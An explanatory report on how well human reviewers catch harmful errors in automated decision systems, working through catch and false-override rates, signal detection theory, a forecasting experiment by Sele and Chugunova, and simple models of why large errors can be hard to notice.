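# Do human reviewers catch the worst errors of automated systems?

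## What is a human reviewer supposed to do, and which machine errors are the worst?

Software now scores the risk that a child will come to harm at home, estimates whether a defendant will return to court, marks suspicious areas on medical scans and ranks job applicants. In many of these settings, a person reviews the output before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. It has lately spread to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and may need someone's approval before they delete a file or send a payment.

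Organisations put a person in the loop partly because they expect that person to stop the machine's mistakes, including very bad ones. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act reflects the same expectation by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Researchers can test whether people do stop the worst mistakes, but only after defining what counts as stopping a mistake and which mistakes are the worst.

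In this report, the *reviewer* is the person who checks a machine's output. A *recommendation* is that output as the reviewer sees it, whether a score, a forecast, a diagnosis or a proposed action. An *override* is any change to or rejection of a recommendation, good or bad.

### One decision from start to finish

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist reads this output alongside the images. The paper divides the radiologist's task into monitoring for false alarms and missed bleeds, assessing whether a mistake would endanger the patient, deciding whether to override the software, and intervening, which here means rewriting the report.

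The radiologist may also have private information, meaning relevant facts that the machine did not use. For example, the radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs that morning and takes blood thinners, while the software analyzed only the image.

Review can break down at any of these steps. A radiologist who spots the missed bleed but has no authority to change the report protects the patient no better than one who never saw it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for the reviewer: enough power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A job too dull for anyone to concentrate on fails the third condition.

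Reviewers sometimes never learn whether their decisions were right. Suppose the software gives a low probability of a bleed, the radiologist agrees and the patient goes home. If she returns two days later with a worse bleed, the hospital learns that both were wrong. If she goes to a different hospital, the first one may never find out. A judge who detains a defendant can't learn whether that person would have come back to court. So reviewers can work for years with little feedback on their overrides.

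AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, lists several jobs for human reviewers besides catching errors, including giving reasons for a decision, treating its subjects with dignity, carrying the legal or moral responsibility, and signalling that some regulatory work has taken place. A reviewer could do most of these without correcting a mistake. But the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), ties *effective* oversight to a tangible improvement in outcomes, for example by preventing or mitigating harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether a reviewer missed something.

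### Large errors, harmful errors and obvious errors

"The worst errors" can mean the largest, the most harmful or the most obvious. An error can be one of these without being the others, which is easy to miss because people seldom distinguish them in ordinary speech. Some invented cases show the difference.

A large error can be harmless. For example, hospital software might forecast a 30-day stay for a patient who goes home after three. The error harms nobody if managers use the forecast only to estimate roughly how many beds they will need next month, and errors in the other direction cancel it out.

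A tiny error can be harmful. For example, a clinic sends every patient who scores 70 or more on a 100-point risk scale for a scan the same day. Because of a data fault, a patient whose score should be 71 gets 69 and waits a week for treatment that was needed that afternoon.

An obvious error can be small and harmless. For example, if a draft letter to a female patient begins "Dear Mr", any reviewer will notice the mistake, but it has no effect on her treatment.

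The size of an error is the simplest of these to measure, because it is the distance between the recommendation and the truth, or the later outcome. But a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If software gives a patient a 20% risk of a stroke and she has one, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because one in five such patients should have a stroke if the score is accurate. It takes many cases to show that the scores are off.

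How much harm an error does depends on what people do with the recommendation. Its obviousness depends on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues point out that a reviewer notices a problem only if the telling cues are available and the reviewer picks them out and reads them correctly, so even an enormous error is not obvious if it has no visible cue. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which fairly clearly makes harm the sense of "worst" that matters most. By that standard, catching every trivial error, such as a wrong "Dear Mr", achieves very little.

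### Counting what review fixes and what it spoils

Two rates describe a reviewer's record. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The *false-override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. People who argue for human review tend to think of the catch rate, but the false-override rate can matter just as much, because correct recommendations usually far outnumber wrong ones.

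Write e for the machine's error rate, h for the catch rate and f for the false-override rate. Then, as a share of all recommendations:

**errors after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f**

The left-hand term counts the machine's errors that get past the reviewer, and the right-hand term counts the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose there are 1,000 recommendations, with e = 10%, h = 60% and f = 5%. The machine makes 100 errors, of which the reviewer fixes 60 and misses 40. The reviewer also makes 5% of the 900 correct recommendations wrong, which adds 45 errors. The total after review is 85, only 15 fewer than before, even though the reviewer catches most of the machine's errors.

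*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of this formula, which shows where the two rates come from when the answer is yes or no. A reviewer catches a wrong recommendation by reaching the right answer independently and keeping it when the machine disagrees, and wrongly overrides a correct one by reaching the wrong answer and keeping that. So a reviewer who judges 80% of cases correctly alone, and who keeps 75% of their right answers and 25% of their wrong ones when the machine disagrees, will have a catch rate of 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% and a false-override rate of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, as in the example.

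This example overstates how well people respond to disagreement. Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks that included skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predicting rearrest. When people's first answer clashed with the machine's, they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the machine was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Replacing the example's 75% and 25% with these figures raises the imaginary reviewer's catch rate to 64% and the false-override rate to about 13%. The 1,000 recommendations then contain about 155 errors, more than the machine made alone.

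The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's, which is probably also too optimistic. Berger and colleagues also looked at how a second person, judging alone, would settle these disagreements. That person was right 71% of the time when the machine was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that the cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too.

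### Sensitivity and readiness to override

A high catch rate can come from good judgement or simply from a willingness to override. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every wrong one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on uncertain evidence, separates good judgement from willingness to override, and Langer and colleagues propose applying it to human oversight.

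Each recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer must set a threshold of suspicion and override any recommendation above it. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates wrong recommendations from correct ones. *Readiness to override*, which the theory calls response bias, is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

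Both can be worked out from the two rates. Sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The position of the line is c = −[z(h) + z(f)]/2, with a negative value for someone quick to override. (These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, which real data often violate.)

The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example from memory research. One person recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims to recognise 50% of new ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.0, and they differ only in how readily they answer yes.

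In the next example, reviewers with those same rates check the 1,000 recommendations from before, 100 of which are wrong, as does a more reluctant reviewer with the same sensitivity.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reluctant | 46% | 1.8% | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 16 | 144 | 160 |
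| Quick to override | 98% | 50% | 2 | 450 | 452 |

The three reviewers are equally good at telling correct machine outputs from incorrect ones, but the one who catches nearly all the machine's errors leaves more than four times as many errors as the machine made. The reviewer who leaves the fewest errors misses over half of the machine's.

According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), how readily a reviewer should overrule the machine depends on how common the problem is, on sensitivity, and on the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes. If each missed error did 20 times the harm of an added one, the reluctant reviewer would leave about 1,100 units of harm, the quick one 490 and the balanced one 464. Reluctance would then be the worst of the three approaches, even though the reviewers' skill hadn't changed.

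Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how much evidence people require before making a judgment. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI model that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. The experiment examined the threshold for saying "present", not for overriding the machine, but two groups of reviewers can likewise be right equally often and make a different mix of mistakes.

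*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a radiologist may pass over a visible bleed because the software highlighted nothing. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. Aversion makes a reviewer quicker to override, so it tends to raise both the catch rate and the false-override rate. Automation bias tends to lower both, and it may also reduce sensitivity if the reviewer stops looking at the evidence.

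*Anchoring* occurs when a number or verdict that a person has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. Suppose the right score is 20, the machine gives 80, and the reviewer, who would have said 25 without seeing the machine's score, settles on 55. The reviewer has overridden the machine in the right direction, but the score is still badly wrong. A simple count of catches and misses represents such cases poorly. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) offered one way to handle them, a graded version of signal detection theory in which a response can be partly a hit and partly a miss.

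### Weighting errors by harm

The formula for errors after review gives every error the same weight. To include harm, suppose 90 of the machine's 100 errors are small, with a harm of 1 each, and 10 are serious, with a harm of 20 each. Total harm before review is 90 + 200 = 290.

Two reviewers each catch 60 of the 100 errors. The first catches 60 small errors and none of the serious ones, leaving 30 small and 10 serious errors with a total harm of 230. The second catches 50 small errors and all 10 serious ones, leaving 40 small errors with a total harm of 40. The first reviewer lets through almost six times as much harm as the second, despite having the same catch rate.

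A reviewer who caught 60% of each kind would leave 116. That figure is a useful benchmark, since it is what review achieves when the seriousness of an error makes no difference to the chance of catching it. (The needless overrides do harm too, and a full account would add it in.)

An average catch rate of 60% is compatible with all of these results, so it cannot show whether reviewers catch the worst errors. Researchers need the catch rate at each level of error size or harm to see whether it rises, falls or stays flat as errors get worse.

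## Do reviewers step in more often when a recommendation is least accurate?

If reviewers are to stop a machine's worst mistakes, they should override it more often as its errors grow. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this in an online experiment and found a slight tendency in the other direction. People changed the least accurate recommendations a little less often than the rest, and by a smaller amount when they did change them. ("Worst" here means largest, since a bad forecast in this experiment harmed nobody.)

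The result gives good reason to doubt that people in this position step in much more often when errors are large. It is weaker evidence that they step in less often, mainly because the large errors came from only about five cases.

### The forecasting task

Participants had to forecast each American high-school student's percentile in a nationwide maths test. A student at the 70th percentile did better than about 70% of those who took the test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, including race, family income group and education, region, favourite subject, the job the student hoped to have at 30, and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. The students were real and came from a US government survey, so Sele and Chugunova knew their true percentiles and could measure the error in every recommendation.

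Each profile came with an estimate from either a statistical model or a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had built the model for earlier research on algorithm aversion, and the human estimates came from a preliminary study in which 200 Americans made the same forecasts. Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates that were within two percentiles of the model's. They told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but not that the two would give nearly the same number for each student. Because the advice was almost identical, any difference in how people treated the two sources had to come from what they thought of the source.

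All 292 participants made forecasts for the same 20 students in the same order, in four blocks of five, and chose a source before each block. The 108 who had to delegate used the source's estimate as their forecast. The other 184 were reviewers, who found the estimate already filled in and could submit it or change it to any number.

In 40% of cases, the software gave reviewers the source they hadn't asked for, and they could see this on the screen. The study reassigned them because someone who prefers the model might also be unusually good at checking it. It could then compare reviewers who had chosen their source with those who had it imposed on them.

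Participants received 5 Swiss francs for turning up and a bonus that depended on one of their 20 forecasts, drawn at random. A forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned 15 francs. The bonus fell by 3 francs for every further 5 percentiles and was zero beyond 25. Participants didn't learn during the experiment how accurate the forecasts were, because people who use such software at work often don't find out straight away either.

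### How reviewers treated large errors

Sele and Chugunova counted the least accurate quarter of recommendations as large errors. These were at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average adjustment, where reviewers made one | 11.3 percentiles | 9.6 percentiles |
| Average adjustment, counting unchanged ones as zero | about 7.2 percentiles | about 5.8 percentiles |

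The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. The differences in the top two rows were statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p < 0.001) and didn't depend on the cutoff for a large error. When Sele and Chugunova treated error size as continuous, reviewers were still less likely to intervene and made smaller changes as the error grew. The pattern was much the same for both sources.

The reviewers had a financial reason to do better. They earned no bonus for leaving a recommendation unchanged when it was at least 26 percentiles off. If a recommendation was 30 percentiles too high and a reviewer lowered it by a typical 9.6, the forecast would still be more than 20 percentiles off and would earn only 3 of the possible 15 francs.

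The reviewers readily overrode the system, changing 63% of its recommendations even though submitting the number already on the screen would have been easier. But their overrides had almost no connection with where the large errors were. If any adjustment counts as a warning that a recommendation is badly wrong, their sensitivity is z(0.60) − z(0.64), or about −0.1. Choosing which recommendations to adjust at random would give a sensitivity of zero.

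### Twenty students, five large errors

The gap between 64% and 60% is small. The average reviewer adjusted about 3.0 of the five or so large errors, and would have adjusted 3.2 at the rate for smaller errors.

All the reviewers saw the same 20 students, and the two sources gave nearly the same estimate for each, so the size of the error depended almost entirely on the student's profile. The quarter of cases with the largest errors therefore came from only about five students. The 184 reviewers made 3,680 decisions, which is plenty of evidence about how people treated these particular students but much less about how they treat large errors in general.

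Sele and Chugunova accounted for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other. In some analyses they clustered the standard errors by participant, which widens the margin of uncertainty. In others they compared each participant's decisions only with that participant's other decisions. Neither method accounts for the peculiarities of the profiles, which stay the same however many people see them.

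One unusual profile could explain the whole gap. Suppose reviewers adjusted four of the five large errors 64% of the time, as often as the smaller ones, but adjusted the fifth only 44% of the time because something about that student made the estimate look right. The average for large errors would then be 60%.

Such a gap could also arise by chance. Suppose adjustment rates vary from profile to profile with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (a guess, for illustration), for reasons unrelated to error size. If the 20 profiles were split at random into groups of five and fifteen, the two groups' average rates would differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time.

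Reviewers were less likely to adjust very low recommendations (below the 42nd percentile) and very high ones (above about the 65th). If several of the large errors were in those ranges, reviewers may have left them alone because of how low or high the recommendations were, regardless of their accuracy. The fixed order could also matter, since reviewers would have seen a large error near the end only after making a dozen or more forecasts.

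Researchers could run a stronger test by drawing a different set of students for each reviewer from a pool of hundreds, then accounting for differences between profiles as well as between reviewers. An even stronger test would vary the error for the same student profile, so that some reviewers saw an estimate 10 percentiles off and others saw one 35 percentiles off.

None of this shows that these reviewers were good at stopping large errors. With the same guess of 8 points, the results are consistent with reviewers adjusting large errors anywhere from about 13 percentage points less often than smaller ones to about 5 points more often. Even in the most favourable case, they would have adjusted 69% of large errors and 64% of smaller ones, still far from the "emergency brake" that Sele and Chugunova say reviewers failed to be.

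As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the experiment, or a detailed criticism of its main result. Collins (2025) says this is common in the field in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. He has read hundreds of experiments on how people work with algorithms, and he complains that researchers rarely register their plans in advance and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. He advises changing one's mind only very slightly about a new result until independent, preregistered replications agree with it. He doesn't discuss this experiment, but his advice seems right for a four-point gap that rests on about five students.

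### What the reviewers could have known

The reviewers saw only the nine facts that the model used, so they had no obvious way of knowing that a particular student had done much better or worse than others with a similar profile. People who can't tell large errors from small ones should adjust both about equally often, which is close to what happened. Missing information may therefore explain most of the result, even if the reviewers had no special reluctance to correct large errors.

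The participants may have known even less than the nine facts suggest. They were in Switzerland, their average age was 24 and just over half were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. They received explanations of American terms such as the PSAT, a practice test for college admission, but an American maths teacher might still understand much better, from experience, what it means when a student takes the PSAT twice and has three friends who aren't going to college.

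The result may not apply to people with more information. Experienced child-protection workers, who had facts that their software lacked, seem to have done better than the reviewers in this study. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and information could change the outcome, but they doubt that the change would always be an improvement. Experts may follow advice less closely than other people do, which makes their forecasts worse if the advice is good. Some software also uses far more facts than a person can take in, so its reviewers might have less information than the software does.

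In this experiment, review made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants delegated and 18.0 when they could adjust the recommendations (p = 0.04). The 0.6-percentile loss is surprisingly small given that reviewers moved the recommendations by 6.9 percentiles on average, counting the unchanged ones as zero. Their good and bad changes must have nearly cancelled out. If nobody moved past the right answer, about 54% of the total movement was away from it and 46% was towards it.

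People can lower accuracy by more than this when the model is good. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right about 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. Other participants, helped by a much weaker model, were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than that model alone. Participants chose between two categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether people notice larger errors, but it supports the finding that reviewers' changes can lower accuracy.

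### Does it matter where the recommendation came from?

Sele and Chugunova's reviewers adjusted the model's recommendations and the human ones equally often. When they did make a change, however, they moved the human estimates further, by about 11.4 percentiles compared with 10.5 for the model's. Since the estimates were almost identical, this looks like a mild automation bias. (The authors' own summary, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, describes participants as less likely to adjust the algorithm's recommendations. The estimates in the full paper show a difference only in the size of the changes.)

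A larger and more recent experiment gives this finding some support. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a grade of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

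When the student deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. The gap grew to 0.3 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the student deserved a 2, the label made no detectable difference. People may therefore defer to a machine more when it is too harsh than when it is too generous, a pattern that an average over all errors would hide.

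Why they did so is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI grader is competent. But the teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own grade. The paper also reports that they thought human graders were more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The grade was always wrong by three points, so this experiment can't show whether teachers correct larger errors more often. It does show that they can leave much of an error uncorrected even when the right answer is easy to work out. Whichever label they saw, their grades were on average at least roughly half as far from the fair grade as the original 5.

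Letting people choose their source didn't make them better reviewers either. In the forecasting experiment, reviewers adjusted 62% of the recommendations from a source they had chosen and 65% of those from a source imposed on them, a difference that disappeared in some of the analyses. Their adjustments didn't differ in size or accuracy. An organisation therefore can't count on better checking if it gives the job to the people who most like using the algorithm.

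### The right to adjust made the model more popular

Participants who had to delegate chose the model over the human source 66% of the time, although they had been told that the two were equally accurate. Those who could adjust the recommendation chose the model 7 percentage points more often. Most of the increase came from people who chose the model in all four blocks.

Reviewers were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 among those who delegated. Their forecasts were slightly worse, but they got no feedback, so they could not have known. Participants were also asked how often a person should stay in the loop when algorithms make important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and over 30% answered 100.

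In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, also describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much less certain evidence that the human reduces its errors. The overview is partly about patients and others affected by the decisions. A patient may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did nothing to make it more accurate.

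Greater use of a model can be worth some loss of accuracy if the alternative is bad enough. In this experiment, the human and model estimates were equally good, so using the model more gained nothing. Review added 0.6 percentiles to the average error and moved 7 in every 100 choices from the human to the model. That shift would have made up for the added error only if the human estimates had been worse than the model's by at least 0.6 ÷ 0.07, or nearly 9 percentiles. The model's estimates were off by about 17 percentiles, so the human ones would have had to be off by about 26, roughly where Sele and Chugunova began to call an error large.

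## Why can the largest errors be the hardest to notice?

Reviewers don't know the true outcome, so they can see how far a machine's recommendation differs from their own view of the case, but not how large its error is. If a reviewer expects a student to finish at the 60th percentile and the machine predicts the 85th, the 25-point gap looks equally suspicious whether the student actually finishes at the 60th, the 85th or the 20th.

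Reviewers can therefore pick out large errors only if large errors tend to come with large disagreements. A small model illustrates when that happens, but its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence about real reviewers.

### Error and disagreement

The truth about a case is the sum s + u, where s is the best estimate that the case file supports and u is the effect of everything the file doesn't reveal. If a student's file supports the 70th percentile, but she had flu on the day of the test and finished at the 45th, then s is 70 and u is −25.

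The machine may misread the file, so its recommendation is s + a, where a is the misreading. The reviewer may misread the file too, and would say s + b. This gives:

**error = (s + a) − (s + u) = a − u**

**disagreement = (s + a) − (s + b) = a − b**

Only a appears in both the machine's error and the reviewer's disagreement with it. The student's flu makes the error larger but doesn't affect the disagreement, while the reviewer's misreading creates disagreement without changing the error.

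Now suppose that a, u and b are independent and each follows a normal curve centred on zero. If Va, Vu and Vb are their variances (the squares of their standard deviations), the correlation between error and disagreement is:

**Va ÷ √[(Va + Vu)(Va + Vb)]**

If a machine reads the file well but outcomes often depend on things the file doesn't show, the standard deviations might be 5 for a, 20 for u and 10 for b. The correlation is then 25 ÷ √(425 × 125), or about 0.11. Swapping the first two numbers gives a case where the file nearly determines the outcome but the machine often misreads it. The correlation rises to about 0.87, although the machine's errors are just as large overall.

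These correlations reflect whether the machine is too high or too low, as well as the size of its error. To compare size alone, we can correlate the squared error with the squared disagreement. In this model, that correlation is the square of the original one, or about 0.01 in the surprising field and 0.75 with the faulty machine.

Suppose the reviewer changes any recommendation that is more than 15 points from their own view. The table gives the chance of a change.

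| Machine's error | Surprising field (a = 5, u = 20) | Faulty machine (a = 20, u = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 20 points | 18% | 64% |
| 40 points | 19% | 98% |

Large errors are almost impossible to notice when they are due to chance, but they stand out when they are due to a faulty machine. More careful reading wouldn't help much with chance errors. Even a reviewer who never misread the file would only raise the correlation in the surprising field from 0.11 to 0.24. The percentile experiment was probably closer to the chance case, since nine facts leave a lot about a student unknown.

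The figures in the table are for a reviewer who forms an independent view, but anchoring on the machine's recommendation can shrink the disagreement before the reviewer notices it. If anchoring moves the reviewer's view halfway towards the recommendation, the chance that the reviewer changes a 40-point error from the faulty machine falls from 98% to about 75%. This is one reason to test whether reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

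### What could make the link negative?

In this model, the correlation can be close to zero but never below it. The model can therefore explain why people would change large errors about as often as small ones, but not why they would change them less often. If the small gap in the percentile experiment wasn't an accident of the 20 profiles, something outside the model must have caused it.

One possible reason is that the reviewers in Sele and Chugunova's study tended to leave very high and very low recommendations alone, and these can be wrong by more. A prediction of the 50th percentile can't be wrong by more than about 50 points, but a prediction of the 85th can be wrong by nearly 85.

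It wouldn't take much of this to produce the gap. Suppose 10 of the 20 recommendations are very high or very low, and reviewers change 53% of those and 73% of the others. The overall rate is then 63%, as in the experiment, though the split is a guess. If three of the five largest errors are among the very high or very low recommendations, reviewers will change 61% of the large errors and 64% of the smaller ones, even though they aren't responding to error size at all.

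Another possible reason is that a cue misleads the reviewer and the machine in the same way. For example, both might overrate a student who wants to be an engineer and names maths as a favourite subject. If the shared mistake is c, the machine's recommendation becomes s + a + c and the reviewer's view becomes s + b + c. The machine's error grows by c, but its disagreement with the reviewer is still a − b.

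A shared mistake of this kind weakens the link between error and disagreement, but doesn't by itself make the link negative. For the link to be negative, people and machines would have to agree most closely when the cue misleads them. For example, nine files in ten might be ambiguous, with the machine wrong by 10 points on each and the reviewer disagreeing with it by 15. The tenth might contain a vivid but misleading detail that leads both to nearly the same answer, so that they disagree by only 5 points although the machine is wrong by 40. A reviewer who questions only the larger disagreements will then question the nine small errors and approve the large one.

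Some evidence suggests that people and machines make similar mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and large language models on forecasting and social science questions. The two sets of errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

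However, errors can be correlated even if no cue misleads anyone. When something unforeseeable happens, everybody who made a sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction. In the small model, the machine's error is a − u and the reviewer's would be b − u, where u is the surprise they share. In the surprising field, the two errors have a correlation of about 0.87, although the machine and the reviewer misread the file independently. Byun and Wilder's finding is therefore consistent with a shared misleading cue, but also with unforeseeable events.

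Shared errors are a problem for the reviewer whatever their cause. Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but not how accurate the AI is. This is realistic because it is easy to get many forecasts from an AI but hard to find out which were right. If the AI's errors are unrelated or negatively related to the person's, and its forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree, the person can always use its forecasts to do better than working alone.

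If the errors are positively related, the person can be sure of a benefit only when:

**γ < δ × the share of variance in the person's forecasts that is noise**

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. For example, if δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance in the person's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. The better the person is, the less noise there is, and the less overlap in errors it takes to remove the guarantee. (If the person knew exactly how accurate the AI was, they could benefit from any new information in its forecasts.)

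People also seem to read too much into agreement with an AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, who found that radiologists didn't allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent signs would be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that more overlap narrows the range of AI ability over which a person and an AI can do better together than either can alone.

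### Judging a fact and forecasting an event

How much of an error is due to chance depends partly on whether the reviewer is judging a present fact or a future event. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the truth at the time, from prognostic tasks, which are about what will happen later.

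A patient either has a bleed in the head now or doesn't, so a radiologist who is unsure whether the first scan missed one can reduce u by asking for another scan. A judge can't remove all of u by checking a defendant's file more carefully, because whether the defendant turns up in court next month may depend on an illness or a missed bus that hasn't happened yet.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias comes from diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or diagnosing a disease. Most discussion of algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, such as sales, students' results or whether a defendant will be rearrested. Applying findings from one kind of task to the other is therefore risky. A pilot who misses a fault shown on the instruments has overlooked available evidence, but when a judge accepts a low risk score and the defendant later fails to appear,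 there may have been no evidence for the judge to overlook.

Whether a reviewer can notice an error depends on the evidence they can get, not on whether the event lies in the future. The students in the percentile experiment had already taken their test, but the reviewers couldn't look up the results, so their task was much like forecasting. A forecast can also contain a mistake about the present. If a database fault causes a risk score to leave out a defendant's previous convictions, the score is already wrong when the judge sees it, and a judge who has the criminal record can notice. In the model, that mistake is part of *a*.

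Judging reviewers by later outcomes is therefore harsh. When the machine turns out to be 40 points wrong in the surprising field, its misreading of the file accounts for only about 2.4 of those points on average, compared with about 37.6 for the faulty machine. A reviewer who misses a 40-point error in the surprising field has usually missed very little that was in the file.

### When the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't

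Private information lets the reviewer see part of u. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers on a child-protection hotline whose software scores risk from administrative records. The workers have the records too, but they also hear what the caller says. If a caller describes a danger at home that isn't in the records, the worker can see that a low score may be wrong.

If the reviewer in the surprising field knows enough to account for half the variance in u, the correlation between error and disagreement rises from 0.11 to about 0.61, even though the machine is no worse and the reviewer reads the file no better. Without private information, the reviewer can only correct the machine's misreading of the file. If the machine reads the file perfectly, every disagreement comes from the reviewer's mistake, and every override replaces the best available estimate with a worse one.

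A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the machine. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that experts can add information even when their predictions are much worse than an algorithm's. For example, a doctor may be worse than software at reading X-rays but notice that the patient is struggling to breathe. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) therefore argues that organisations should often ask whether human judgement improves the best algorithm they could feasibly use, rather than whether people beat the algorithm on average.

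*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a way to look for such information. Its method groups cases that no algorithm in a given class can usefully tell apart, then uses human judgements to predict the outcomes within each group. If patients whom the doctors rate as more urgent turn out to be sicker than others in the same group, the doctors must be using information that the algorithms aren't.

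Reviewers who have more information can still decide badly if they rely on the wrong parts of it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected extra facts from case reports, including homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm, but worse at predicting those of the others. The judges who beat the algorithm may have been better at choosing which extra facts to use, but with so few judges, the evidence is only suggestive.

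### Averaging when the reviewer should choose

Even reviewers with good private information may not use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the machine's, giving each about the same weight in every case. They call this naïve advice weighting:

**final answer = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × machine's prediction**

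The trouble is that w stays nearly constant, whether or not the person knows something important that the machine doesn't.

Suppose a machine predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager knows that a nearby festival has just ordered 60 more, which the machine's data don't include, so she expects to sell 160. If she gives the two predictions equal weight, she will stock 130 and run out. The next week the machine again predicts 100. This time the manager has only a hunch that the shop will sell 120. Equal weighting gives 110, but the best estimate is still 100 because the hunch adds no information.

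No fixed weight works for both weeks. If the manager puts 90% of the weight on her own prediction, she gets 154 in the first week, which is close, but 118 in the second. If she puts 10% on it, she gets 102 in the second week but only 106 in the first. She needs to correct fully for the festival and ignore the hunch.

(Averaging can help a little without private information, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. In the surprising field, the best weight on the reviewer's own view is 0.2. But this only reduces the standard deviation of the error from about 20.6 to 20.5, since averaging does nothing about u.)

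Giving fixed weights to the system's recommendation and the reviewer's own judgment is especially bad for large errors that the reviewer could have corrected. With equal weights, a reviewer who knows that a recommendation is 10 points too low raises it by only 5 points, and one who knows that it is 60 points too low raises it by only 30. To an observer, the 30-point change seems like a strong intervention, even though an error of 30 points remains.

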